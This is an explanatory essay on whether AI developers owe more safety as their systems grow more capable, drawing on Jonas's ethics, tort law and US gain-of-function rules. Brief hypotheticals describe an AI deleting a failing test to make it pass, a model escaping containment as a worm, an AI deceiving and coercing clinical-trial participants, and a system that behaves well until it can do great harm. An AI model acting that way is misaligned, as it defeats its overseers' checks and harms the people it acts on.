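# Do developers of more capable AI systems owe more safety?

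## The claim and its terms

An AI developer is a company or research group that builds and trains AI systems, such as the language models behind chatbots. In a few years, these systems have gone from completing sentences to writing software for hours without supervision. Many people who work on AI safety and AI law hold that such gains bring duties. The simplest version of their claim is that a developer who makes a system able to do more harm owes more care.

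Hardly anyone would dispute that makers of more powerful explosives owe more safety. The claim is harder to judge for AI, partly because most gains in capability are dual-use, meaning that people can turn them to good or bad ends. A model that finds security flaws, for example, can help either a burglar or a bank. The claim is also harder to judge because "more powerful" covers several properties.

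### Capability, autonomy and coherence

Capability is what a system can do when it tries, regardless of what it is inclined or allowed to do. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to pick a lock, but explains it well once someone gets around the refusal, had the capability all along. Autonomy is how much a system does, and for how long, without a person approving its steps. Coherence is how consistently a system's actions serve the same aims across situations and over time.

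A system can have capability, autonomy or coherence without much of the other two, but people conflate them because the AI systems in the news tend to have some of each. A chatbot that gives expert tax advice is capable, but it is neither autonomous nor coherent if it does nothing until somebody types and contradicts itself when the customer rephrases the question. A music player on shuffle has autonomy and little else, since it plays all night without anyone approving a song but can only play files and picks each track at random. A spelling checker has only coherence if it suggests "colour" for "color" in every document and never changes a letter until the writer clicks.

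Misalignment means that a system acts on aims its developers or users did not intend. For example, a programming assistant told to get a failing test to pass might delete the test. This differs from incompetence, where the assistant tries to repair the program and fails. It also differs from misuse, where the bad aim comes from a person, such as a fraudster who asks for a convincing fake bank letter and gets one. A badly misaligned system can be harmless if it is too weak to do damage, and a fraudster can do great damage with a very capable system that is not misaligned.

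A safety obligation is a moral, legal or self-imposed duty to prevent harm from a system, for example by testing it, adding safeguards, monitoring it or withholding it. These duties can differ, so a company can obey every law and still break its own published promises or wrong the people its product hurts.

### Three meanings of "proportional"

The claim that safety duties should grow in proportion to capability could refer to any of three rules. A graduated duty becomes more demanding as capability rises, but at no fixed rate. A threshold duty applies only once a system passes a stated level of capability. A fixed-ratio duty requires the developer to keep its safety effort at a set share of its capability effort.

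Alder, a hypothetical developer, spent $100 million developing its first model and a further $10 million on safety. The model can do programming jobs that take a person one hour, and it scores 40 out of 100 on a test of how much it would help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. Alder's second model costs $400 million to develop, can do eight-hour jobs and scores 55. The threshold rule requires extra safeguards at a score of 60, while the fixed-ratio rule requires safety spending equal to a tenth of development costs.

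| Rule | Second model as described | If it scored 61 | If it scored 55 but cost only $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduated duty | More care than for the first model; Alder must judge how much | Somewhat more again | Same as for the $400 million model |
| Threshold duty | Nothing new | All the extra safeguards at once | Nothing new |
| Fixed-ratio duty | $40 million on safety | $40 million on safety | $5 million on safety |

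The last column shows a problem with the fixed ratio. Alder has found a cheaper way to train a much more capable model, so its safety budget falls to half of what the first model got. The rule ties safety spending to spending on capability, which can fall while capability rises. The rule still has the advantage that an auditor can count money, while capability has no single unit. Alder's second model does jobs eight times as long as the first and scores a little over a third higher on the pathogen test, and it is unclear which of those figures should determine how much care Alder owes.

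Under a threshold, Alder's rise from 40 to 55 adds no new duty and the next six points trigger the full duty, although the danger itself is unlikely to rise so abruptly. A graduated duty requires Alder to do more with each rise, but it doesn't specify how much more. A company in a hurry could raise its safety budget from $10 million to $11 million and claim to have met the duty.

Rule-makers can combine graduated and threshold duties. Several thresholds set close together approximate a graduated duty, and a legislature could require any developer past a threshold to spend, say, 5% of its training costs on security audits. Among existing rules, tort law's formula for reasonable care is graduated. An if-then commitment, in which a company promises to have a given safeguard in place once a model reaches a given capability, is a threshold duty that the company has imposed on itself.

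### Jonas on power and responsibility

The best-known philosophical defence of the idea that power brings duty is Hans Jonas's *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. Jonas wrote about the damage modern technology could do to the living world and to future generations.

*Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1973), an essay that preceded the book, begins with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* in praise of human cleverness. Man ploughs the earth and nets fish from the sea, but the earth is tireless and, Jonas adds, the sea is inexhaustible. People who could not exhaust the sea had no reason to think they owed it anything. Ethics could therefore cover only neighbours and contemporaries, and nobody had to answer for the unintended later effects of a well-considered and well-meant act. In Jonas's view, modern technology ended that arrangement,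 because its effects spread across the planet and far into the future, they accumulate, and many are irreversible.

He later condensed the reasoning into a syllogism in a 1981 chapter, *The concept of responsibility*. Technological power has decisively changed the nature and scope of human action. An ethics must match the types and powers of action it governs. So we must review ethical theory and, if necessary, revise it. The conclusion follows, but it is weaker than the claim about developers because it leaves open what the revised theory would require of the powerful.

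Jonas's argument needs a direct link from power to duty. Chernilo (2017), in *Responsibility*, a chapter on Jonas's philosophy, finds this link in the book's statement that "the scope and kind" of human powers "determine" the kind of responsibility people bear. Rosół (2020), in *The Notion of Power in Hans Jonas' Das Prinzip Verantwortung*, quotes a shorter version from a 1976 text: "Power conjoined with reason carries responsibility with it."

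Jonas argued that new kinds of power make us responsible for new things. In 1973 he wrote that the whole biosphere had joined "what we must be responsible for because of our power over it". He also argued that responsibility grows with the extent of our power. His clearest example is the duty to know, since knowledge "must be commensurate with the causal scale of our action". Applied to AI, this would mean that a company releasing a model to a hundred million people has to find out far more about it than a hobbyist running one at home. Jonas conceded that nobody can fully meet this standard, because our ability to predict lags behind our ability to build, and he made admitting ignorance part of the duty. His book adds a rule for acting under such ignorance, which Moser (2016) describes in *Verantwortung im Spannungsfeld zwischen Machtentfaltung und Verletzlichkeit*. When in doubt, the worse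 forecast should take priority over the better one.

Jonas's readers describe more than one relation between power and responsibility in his work. Moser summarises his position as a graduated one, in which people with more power have more responsibility toward the weak. But on Moser's account, our responsibility for nature as a whole arose only when humans became able to endanger and destroy all of it, which is a threshold. Rosół writes that as our influence on the world deepens, our responsibility "expands proportionally". However, the passage Rosół is discussing is about responsibility extending to new things, the biosphere and the survival of mankind, and contains no ratio. Jonas therefore gives some support to both a graduated duty and a threshold, but anyone defending a fixed ratio would need to base it on something else.

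In a passage that Rosół quotes from the book, Jonas separates three degrees of power. The first is power over a nature that seemed inexhaustible. It grew into a second-degree power that drives itself forward and that its users no longer control. Jonas says people now need a third degree, power over that power, so that they can limit it before a catastrophe does. This distinction resolves a problem in applying his theory to AI developers. Jonas derives a person's duty from the power that person holds, but an autonomous system can become more capable while its developer becomes less able to direct or stop it. If duty simply rose and fell with power, a developer who had lost control of a system would owe less, but on Jonas's version that developer's task is to get control back.

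### What power leaves open

The main gap in the argument is the step from having power to owing something in particular. Tiarsmith's (2013) doctoral dissertation on Jonas's book, *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, reconstructs the reasoning. Some things are good in themselves, and whatever is good in itself ought to exist. When such a thing comes under the power of someone who can recognise its worth, this "ought to be" becomes an "ought to do" for that person. Power enters only at the last step, and without the earlier steps it creates no duty. The owner of a clock has complete power over it but owes it nothing, because for Jonas a clock's purpose is really its maker's.

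Jonas's favourite example makes the gap easy to miss. His model of responsibility, as Center for Humans and Nature's *Life and the Ethics of Responsibility* describes it, is the parent of a newborn. The parent has power, the child has worth, and what the child needs is fairly obvious. Without that worth, power is compatible with a very different view. Tiarsmith recalls the Athenians in Thucydides' history, who told the leaders of Melos that right is a question only between equals, and that otherwise the strong do what they can.

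To establish this worth, Jonas argued that every organism strives to preserve itself and so affirms its own existence, and that the capacity to have purposes is good in itself. Tiarsmith thinks that Jonas's case for our duty to keep humanity in existence fails, but that the conclusion can be defended in other ways. Drawing on the philosopher Vittorio Hösle, Tiarsmith objects that existence makes good and evil actions equally possible and so cannot help us tell them apart. Another objection is that the argument seems to apply to all living things, which makes it hard to derive a special duty towards humanity from it.

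Most of this metaphysics is unnecessary for AI. Nearly everyone already accepts that people have a claim not to be injured by other people's products, which largely settles whom the developer owes care to, but not what that care should be. A hungry baby needs food, but the people exposed to a model might be best served by more testing, tighter safeguards, monitoring, or the developer withholding the model, and these can conflict. A developer who withholds a medical model protects patients from its mistakes but also deprives them of its correct diagnoses. Jonas's rule about the worse forecast is less helpful here than it seems, because patients are injured in both forecasts.

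### In itself, or as evidence

Suppose Alder tests its second model thoroughly, fits safeguards, and finds that the model is no more likely to cause harm than the first. Whether Alder still owes more care for the second model depends on why greater capability would call for more care.

A lorry's weight and age both matter for safety, but for different reasons. A heavy lorry would do more damage than a light one if its brakes failed, even if they are perfect now. Age is a sign that the brakes may have worn, so it no longer matters once a mechanic has taken the wheels off and found the brakes sound.

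A capability gain can add to a developer's safety duty in itself or only as evidence of danger. If it matters in itself, the duty grows even when the developer has good direct evidence about how the system behaves, because a more capable system would do more harm if that evidence were wrong or the safeguards failed. Alder would then owe its second model sturdier safeguards and more frequent checks than its first, however reassuring the results. If the gain matters only as evidence, it is a reason to suspect danger that a good enough investigation could replace. Alder would then owe the investigation, and if the results were good, the gain would require nothing more.

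A sceptic may object that weight, too, counts only because of the damage it could do, so everything comes down to risk. That is fair if "risk" includes the size of the harm as well as its likelihood. But the claim that capability matters in itself requires only that a low probability of harm today does not cancel the difference between a small possible harm and a large one. It does not require that power would create duties in a world without danger. Even Jonas did not go that far; in the 1976 text, "power and peril" together reveal a duty.

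The distinction affects how rules should be drafted. If capability is only evidence of danger, regulators who base a rule on it should be ready to drop that rule when they have a better measure of danger. A compute threshold, which triggers legal duties according to the number of arithmetic operations used in training, is even less direct, because it uses computing power to estimate capability and capability to estimate risk.

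Each extra hour that a system runs unsupervised removes chances for a person to catch a mistake, so autonomy seems to matter at least partly because it directly increases risk. The effect of coherence is less clear. A system that pursues the same aims everywhere is easier to predict and rely on when the aims are good, but harder to divert when they are bad. Until someone knows the aims, it is hard to tell whether a gain in coherence has made the system more dangerous.

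## Tort law: the care owed by those who create unusual dangers

Tort law lets injured people sue whoever injured them, usually for money. Courts have long used it to decide how much care people owe when they keep bulls, store water above a neighbour's mine or set off explosives. Courts apply negligence to most accidents, which means people pay for the harm they cause only if they failed to take reasonable care. They apply strict liability to a short list of unusual dangers, which means people pay however careful they were.

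### Negligence and the Hand formula

The best-known account of reasonable care comes from a case about a barge that sank in New York Harbor. On 4 January 1944, the Anna C and five other barges broke loose from a pier after a tug's crew adjusted the Anna C's mooring lines. A tanker's propeller punctured its hull, and it sank with a cargo of flour. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The bargee, whose job was to look after the barge, had gone ashore the day before and had no good excuse for his absence.

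In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner of a barge that had broken away had also been careless and so should bear part of the loss. He wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if B is less than P × L. The danger is greater in a storm or a crowded harbour, so the owner may owe more care on one day than on another. Hand also considered the burden of keeping someone aboard, noting that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". He held only that, in a busy wartime harbour, the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours.

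Alder, the hypothetical developer, can use the same formula. Suppose the worst plausible accident would do $1 billion of damage with its first model and $100 billion with its second. Each accident has a 1% chance of happening if Alder takes no precautions. Alder can add four precautions in turn, and it owes each one that costs less than the expected harm it prevents.

| Precaution | Cost | Chance of accident | Harm prevented, first model | Harm prevented, second model | Alder owes it for |
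|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on dangerous requests | $2 million | Falls from 1% to 0.5% | $5 million | $500 million | Both models |
| Outside testing | $18 million | Falls from 0.5% to 0.2% | $3 million | $300 million | Second model only |
| Round-the-clock monitoring | $40 million | Falls from 0.2% to 0.05% | $1.5 million | $150 million | Second model only |
| A year's delay | $500 million | Falls from 0.05% to 0.02% | $0.3 million | $30 million | Neither |

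Alder owes $2 million of precautions for the first model and $60 million for the second. Its bill rises only thirtyfold while the possible damage rises a hundredfold, because the extra precautions are fairly cheap. If testing had cost $250 million and monitoring $140 million, Alder would still have owed both, and its bill would have risen 196-fold. Under the formula, the duty is therefore graduated but has no fixed ratio to the danger, because it also depends on what precautions cost.

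A lower probability can also offset a larger loss. If Alder trained the second model so well that the accident had only a 0.01% chance of happening, the expected harm would be $10 million, the same as for the first model. This is a problem for the view that capability in itself adds to a developer's duty, however good the evidence of safety. But the calculation assumes that Alder knows the probability. If Alder's estimate is too low by a tenth of a percentage point, it has overlooked $1 million of expected harm from the first model and $100 million from the second. Good evidence is therefore more valuable for a more capable model, so ordinary cost-benefit reasoning supports Jonas's duty to know.

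Alder can't defend itself merely by showing that its rivals are no more careful. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owner in breach of the duty of care because the tug lacked a working radio receiver. Tugs commonly went without one, but a radio was cheap compared with the cargo.

Kierans and colleagues apply this to AI through a voluntary framework from NIST, the American standards agency, which suggests that developers should have a plan to halt an unacceptably risky system. They argue that many companies appear to have no such plan and are probably already in breach. A court might well treat the framework as evidence of what is reasonable, but an injured person would also have to show that a plan would have prevented the injury.

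Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that American law, without any new statute, already requires a company to take reasonable care toward everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. In their example, researchers test a model by prompting it to write a computer worm, which escapes through a hole in the company's containment and damages millions of machines. The company may be liable for not having guarded against this. They also expect precautions to become more important as systems become more capable.

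Under a negligence rule, victims still bear much of the harm. Even after Alder has taken every precaution it owes, the second model has a 0.05% chance of causing a $100 billion accident. That is $50 million of expected harm, ten times the harm that remains with the first model, and Alder would not have to pay for any of it.

Courts also tend to ask how carefully someone did something, and seldom whether they should have done it at all. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of a driver who runs someone over in an SUV. The court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether they needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a court is unlikely to ask whether a developer should have built a model that nobody fully understood.

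### Reservoirs, tigers and dynamite

In the 1860s John Rylands and a partner had a reservoir built for their mill, near a coal mine that Thomas Fletcher worked. The reservoir sat above disused mine workings. The water broke through some old shafts and flooded Fletcher's mine. The engineer and contractor had been careless, but the mill owners had taken no part in the work and knew of no weakness.

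In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords held the mill owners liable anyway. Lord Cairns adopted the lower court's rule that anyone who brings onto their land something "likely to do mischief if it escapes" must keep it in at their peril. Lord Cranworth added that the owner is responsible "however careful he may have been". Cairns limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land, later defined as a special use "bringing with it increased danger to others", according to an Oxford University Press podcast for law students.

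Owners of wild animals are strictly liable too. The American rule appears in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the case law that is excerpted in *Strict Liability*, a set of class notes from Lewis & Clark Law School. An animal is wild if its kind has not generally been domesticated and is likely to injure someone unless restrained. A tiger's owner is strictly liable for its first bite, even if the tiger has been gentle for ten years. A dog's owner is strictly liable only if the dog had a dangerous tendency unusual for dogs, the owner knew or had reason to know of it, and it caused the injury.

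Lawmakers could apply either rule to AI. Under a tiger rule, developers would be strictly liable for every model above some level of capability, whatever its test results. Under a dog rule, they would be strictly liable only for models that had shown signs of trouble, which would give developers some reason not to look for those signs. However, the tiger rule depends on how animals of a given kind tend to behave as well as on their strength, which is why a leopard counts as wild and a bull, though stronger, does not. People have centuries of experience with how animals behave, but no comparable experience with new AI models.

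The *Restatement*'s most general rule covers "abnormally dangerous" activities, of which blasting is the standard example. An activity qualifies if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. The class notes give the example of a farmer who burns the straw off his fields, and whose fires escape one time in ten despite proper precautions. Burning straw in these conditions plainly meets the first requirement, but whether it meets the second depends on how many other people do it.

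In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) wants courts to drop the second condition, that the activity be uncommon. He points out that if a dangerous activity justifies strict liability when one person in a town does it, the case is no weaker when hundreds do. He found no other country that limits strict liability to uncommon activities, though some barely let their courts impose it. In England the emphasis is on unusually high risk.

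Shavell argues for strict liability on the grounds that it influences decisions courts can't easily police. A construction firm that has to pay for every crane accident may replace an old crane with a safer one. Under negligence it may keep the old crane, because a victim would struggle to prove that the firm needed a new one. A firm that pays for all the harm it causes also has a reason to do less of a dangerous activity. Under negligence, a firm that takes enough care isn't liable however much of the activity it does.

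### Fletcher on unequal risks

Shavell defends strict liability because it prevents accidents, while the legal scholar George Fletcher defended it as a matter of fairness. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), Fletcher argued that victims have a right to compensation for injuries from "nonreciprocal" risks, meaning risks greater in degree and different in order from those the victims impose in return. A pilot endangers the people in the houses below, who pose no comparable risk to the pilot. Two pilots in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so only a pilot who flew badly should have to pay for a collision. On this view, the mill owners in *Rylands* had to pay because they brought a reservoir to mining country. Fletcher thought the case would have gone the other way if they had built it among other mills with reservoirs.

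The principle behind this is that everyone has a right to roughly the same security from risk. It allows unequal risks, since society may need aeroplanes and blasting, but whoever creates such a risk must compensate the people it injures, however much everyone else benefits. Under Hand's formula, by contrast, victims must bear their own losses if the risk was worth running.

Fletcher's argument fits AI developers well. A company whose model could break into a stranger's bank account exposes that stranger to a danger the stranger could not impose in return. This imbalance grows as models become more capable, but the victim's right to compensation does not become stronger with it, because the company owes compensation for the harm once the risk exceeds the background level that everybody shares.

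Fletcher allowed some excuses, including ignorance that nobody could fairly be expected to avoid. In a Utah case, blasting frightened the mother mink on a nearby farm so badly that they killed 230 of their young, and the court found that no one could have anticipated this. A developer might make the same argument about a model's strange behaviour, but the argument would be less convincing if the developer had publicly warned of that behaviour.

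Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling moral reason to treat unequal risk as decisive. He argues that it matters more who could have avoided the risk and who benefits from the activity. This shift makes little difference to the claim of a bystander whose savings disappear, since the developer could have avoided the risk far more easily and took most of the profit. The case for compensating a daily user of the model is weaker, because that user shares in its benefits and could have stopped using it.

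### Proposals for AI

Law professor Gabriel Weil has made the most developed proposal to apply strict liability to advanced AI. He argues that training and deploying such systems creates risks for outsiders that the developer doesn't pay for. His *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) proposes making developers strictly liable, requiring them to carry more insurance as a model's dangerous capabilities increase, and using punitive damages to charge them for risks too large to insure. He was still presenting these as proposals in February 2026, according to *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), a Harvard Law School notice for one of his talks.

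Weil prefers strict liability because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. A negligence rule rewards a company for following today's best practices, which may not be good enough. If the company has to pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was, it has a reason to look for better practices or to wait.

*The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (Weil 2024) applies the *Restatement*'s test to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Weil thinks such training is clearly not a common activity. He also finds it hard to deny that the risk is highly significant if a system could plausibly cause over $500 million of damage and nobody knows how to make it safe.

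Both steps are open to challenge. The $500 million figure describes the size of a possible loss, and a court would also want some idea of how likely that loss is. Shavell reports that a single company's activity can count as common if it is pervasive in the community, as gas pipelines are. Only a few companies train frontier models, but a developer whose chatbot is widely used in offices could argue that its activity is common in the same sense. If a court agreed, strict liability might no longer apply once the technology had spread.

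Kierans and colleagues would instead expand the duty of care. They distinguish AI systems that are dangerous because of a particular use, such as screening job applicants, from general-purpose models whose capabilities can be a threat regardless of intent. A duty that begins at release would come too late for general-purpose models, because someone might steal the model or it might escape control during development. They therefore want developers to document risks before training, record unexpected capabilities as they appear, and pause to assess them. Their stated aim is safety measures "proportional to AI's capabilities", but they propose no ratio.

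### Proof, bankruptcy and software

Even under strict liability, which removes the need to prove carelessness, victims would have to prove what caused their injury. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that if a thief uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose. Several companies may also have worked on the system, including the developer and whoever adapted it.

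Weil replies that AI harms should at least be easier to trace than the damage from a particular ton of carbon dioxide, though that is a low standard. Kierans and colleagues describe medical cases in which a doctor reviewed an AI system's advice and it was still difficult to tell whose error had hurt the patient. The documentation they propose would help if victims could obtain it. A proposed European directive would have given victims access to some of it for high-risk systems, but the European Commission withdrew the directive in 2025.

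Very large disasters create a different problem, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose Alder is worth $10 billion. Monitoring its second model costs $40 million and prevents $150 million of expected harm to the public. But Alder can lose at most $10 billion in the accident, so even under strict liability, monitoring reduces the company's expected losses by only $15 million, and its shareholders would be better off without the monitoring.

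Compulsory insurance would reduce this gap. If the law made Alder carry $50 billion of liability cover, monitoring would cut the insurer's expected payout by $75 million, so a competent insurer would charge Alder more if it didn't monitor. Weil adds that an insurer is likely to be more cautious than an enthusiastic developer, and that a developer who could not find affordable cover could not deploy. However, van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that insurers can always monitor their customers well, and warn that such uncertain and extreme risks may be uninsurable.

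Weil proposes punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation, for losses too large to insure. He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial that deceives and coerces people into taking part. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each victim would receive $20 million in punitive damages. The company would pay for the risk after this near miss because no court could collect the money after a catastrophe.

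The calculation works only if every such deployment leads to a lawsuit. If only one in ten did, developers would expect to pay a tenth of the $2 billion, and courts would have to award $20 billion each time to have the same effect. Weil recognises the general problem. He calculates that punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only ten times that loss if there are ten. A system that behaved well until it could do enormous damage might cause no near misses.

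American law would also have to change. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and courts dislike awards many times larger than the compensation. In the clinical trial, the ratio would be 200 to one. Weil notes in a summary of his research, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that there is no precedent for basing punitive damages on harm that never happened. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change.

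The American Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made nuclear plant operators buy insurance and capped their liability. Kierans and colleagues would offer AI developers a similar cap in return for certified safety practices. Weil opposes this because the public would bear the losses above the cap, which are the ones he most wants developers to worry about. A cap may help victims get paid quickly, but it reduces a developer's reason to prevent the worst accidents unless the certification is very demanding.

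Courts have also been slower to apply strict liability to software than to explosives. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that, as of 2024, software usually did not count as a "product" under product liability law unless it was part of a physical object. Courts were reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities. They also typically did not hold manufacturers strictly liable for dangerous things they had already sold, which could exempt a developer who publishes a model for anyone to download.

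Van der Merwe and colleagues also worry that strict liability could discourage useful work, because a developer would pay for all the harm its model does but receive only part of the benefit. Weil answers that governments can subsidise the benefits, for example through grants and prizes. This answer is stronger where such subsidies already exist.

### Capability as one input

A court would have to consider what a developer does with a model as well as what the model can do. A trial court held the manufacturer of acrylonitrile, a toxic chemical, strictly liable for shipping it in bulk through a residential part of Chicago. The appeals court reversed this, as Sykes, a Stanford law professor, recounts. A legal handbook, *Causes of Action Under § 519 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts* (2016), quotes the appeals court's view that abnormal danger is a property of activities and not of substances.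 Similarly, the expected harm from a model with the same capability depends on whether a developer keeps it on a disconnected computer, lets it answer questions behind a filter, or gives it control of a company's payments.

A developer's spending tracks expected harm even less closely. Weil criticised SB 1047, a Californian AI bill, for capping civil penalties at a share of training costs, a rule with the same weakness as a fixed-ratio duty.

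Tort law supports a duty of care that rises and falls with expected harm. More capable systems can usually cause greater losses, so their developers owe more care, but better safeguards or a more limited release can offset the increase. If an activity is dangerous enough, strict liability also makes the developer pay for accidents that reasonable care would not have prevented. So far, courts have not treated AI development as dangerous enough for strict liability.

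## Gain-of-function research: rules triggered by making something more dangerous

Unlike most courts, the American officials who fund research on viruses and bacteria must consider, before an experiment starts, whether anyone should do it at all. They can refuse to fund it because it would make a pathogen more dangerous, however good the laboratory is. Their rules are the clearest precedent for rules triggered by a gain in capability alone.

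"Gain of function" means altering an organism so that it acquires a new trait or a stronger version of an old one. The term became prominent through policy debates, and most uses of the technique are harmless, according to The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*. For example, biologists use it to develop vaccines and to make viruses that attack cancer cells. The dispute is about a few experiments that could make a dangerous pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease.

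### The bird flu studies

The dispute began in 2011, after Ron Fouchier's laboratory in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each produced a form of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which respond to flu much as people do. Only about 600 people caught H5N1 between 1997 and early 2013, but more than half of them may have died. Fouchier called his team's virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* (2024).

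The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had paid for both studies, hoping to prepare for a flu pandemic. Critics feared that terrorists would use the papers as instructions. A government advisory board first recommended publishing them with some details removed, then voted in 2012 to publish them in full. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, found the public health argument compelling, according to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024). Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that H5N1 researchers had meanwhile stopped work voluntarily and resumed only in early 2013.

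The new viruses may not have been more dangerous overall. None of the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air died, and the virologist Angela Rasmussen told Undark that it was less virulent than the natural one. Imperiale agreed that a virus can become less virulent as it becomes more transmissible, but warned against assuming that this always happens. Even when it does, a virus that kills a tenth as large a share of the people it infects, but infects a thousand times as many, kills a hundred times as many people.

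### The dual-use dilemma

In 2007, the bioethicists Seumas Miller and Michael Selgelid set out the standard form of the problem behind the publication vote, which is that the same research can sometimes serve both good and bad purposes. In a passage quoted in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, they write that this is a dilemma for the researcher "because of the potential actions of others", such as people who steal a dangerous agent or use the published work. In a well-known example, Australian research that might have led to a way of controlling mouse plagues by sterilisation produced a highly virulent strain of mousepox.

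*Ethical and philosophical consideration of the dual-use dilemma in the biological sciences* (Miller and Selgelid, 2008) concludes that scientists should sometimes avoid even well-intentioned projects when the potential for harmful misuse is great.

Nearly all knowledge has some bad use, so the possibility of misuse alone could become a reason to study nothing. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, avoids this by counting research as a dual-use problem only when the risk of bad use is high enough to make it unclear whether the scientist may go ahead. He also examines a view he calls scientific isolationism, on which scientists may choose their projects without morally appraising how people are likely to use the results. An isolationist could say that stopping readers from misusing the bird flu papers is a job for the police. That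 reply doesn't cover accidents, such as a virus escaping on a technician's glove, because the harm doesn't depend on anyone choosing to misuse the research.

### Biosafety levels

Undark describes the four biosafety levels (BSL) that laboratories use to guard against accidents. At BSL-1, staff work with low-risk microbes and need no special containment equipment. BSL-2 adds self-closing, lockable doors and protective gear such as lab coats and eyewear. Kawaoka's team worked at BSL-3, in scrubs, two pairs of gloves, dedicated shoes with covers, and respirators that filtered the air. At BSL-4, scientists handle the most dangerous pathogens, such as Ebola, and may wear full-body suits with their own air supply.

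Reporting duties can rise with the biosafety level too. A draft policy that NIH (2026) published in August would require laboratories to report every incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4, including a potential exposure. At BSL-2 they would have to report only some incidents, such as a suspected infection of a worker or a leak that could endanger the community.

Under the scheme, a laboratory's duties increase at each of four thresholds. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, borrowed from it for its AI Safety Levels. The scheme covers how a laboratory should contain an agent of a given hazard, but not whether anyone should create a more hazardous one. The official who oversaw compliance for Kawaoka's team said it "did everything and more" to follow best practice, but this did not satisfy the critics, because they objected to making the virus at all.

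### From review to prohibition

The first American policy to respond to this objection came in March 2012. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, it required a review of research that made certain agents more lethal or transmissible, or otherwise increased their harmful consequences. Reviewers could ask for a plan to reduce the risk, and if the plan was not enough, the government could classify the research or stop funding it.

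Three accidents in 2014 strengthened the critics' case. Dozens of workers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to live anthrax. Six vials of smallpox virus turned up in an unsecured storeroom on the NIH campus. The CDC then disclosed that it had shipped a dangerous flu virus by mistake. None of these accidents involved a gain-of-function experiment, but they made it harder to trust laboratories to contain dangerous pathogens. A few months later, the Obama administration paused new funding for gain-of-function studies on influenza and certain coronaviruses while it assessed the risks and benefits.

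The pause ended in 2017, when a committee in the health department began reviewing proposals case by case. One of its principles was that a proposal should be approved only if no safer method could answer the same question equally well.

After the Covid-19 pandemic, the Biden administration tried to combine the rules for dual-use research of concern and for work on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential in a single 2024 policy. The policy would require special review for more studies, though fewer than under an earlier proposal, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a prominent critic of gain-of-function work, gave the policy an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024), and some scientists who worried about overregulation were also fairly optimistic.

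The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). On 5 May, President Trump signed an order to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), also called for suspending federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research". NIH suspended projects that seemed to fit that description, but the deadline passed with no new policy. Reason (2025) reported that by September, critics who had welcomed the order feared that no meaningful restrictions would follow.

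The replacement came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for research on a biological agent if the research meets two conditions. First, it must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, which include making the agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist treatment, changing which hosts it infects, and bringing back an extinct agent. Second, the research could have significant negative consequences for society.

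Projects that might produce such an outcome go to a new independent board, which is meant to make sure that they don't. Researchers have to submit a risk mitigation plan that changes the experiment so that the dangerous gain does not occur. The policy specifies that this is not a plan for doing the dangerous research safely. In tort law a better safeguard can offset a greater danger, but under the 2026 policy no safeguard makes a prohibited gain fundable. None of these rules comes closer to treating capability as important in itself.

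The prohibition still covers only federal money, and extending it to privately funded research would require a new law. Agencies had until mid-November to issue detailed guidance. At that point, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a page of regulatory updates, still described the NIH-flagged research as paused until NIH set its own requirements.

### What counts as a dangerous gain

A definition broad enough to cover every dangerous experiment also covers harmless ones. During the 2014 pause, Andrew Pekosz of Johns Hopkins University had to stop all his laboratory work on seasonal flu, although he told Undark that he had not proposed to create a new virus. Christopher Brooke of the University of Illinois lost a few months of work on a strain he describes as low-risk. These are the scientists' own assessments, but the government also later judged some of the halted projects low-risk.

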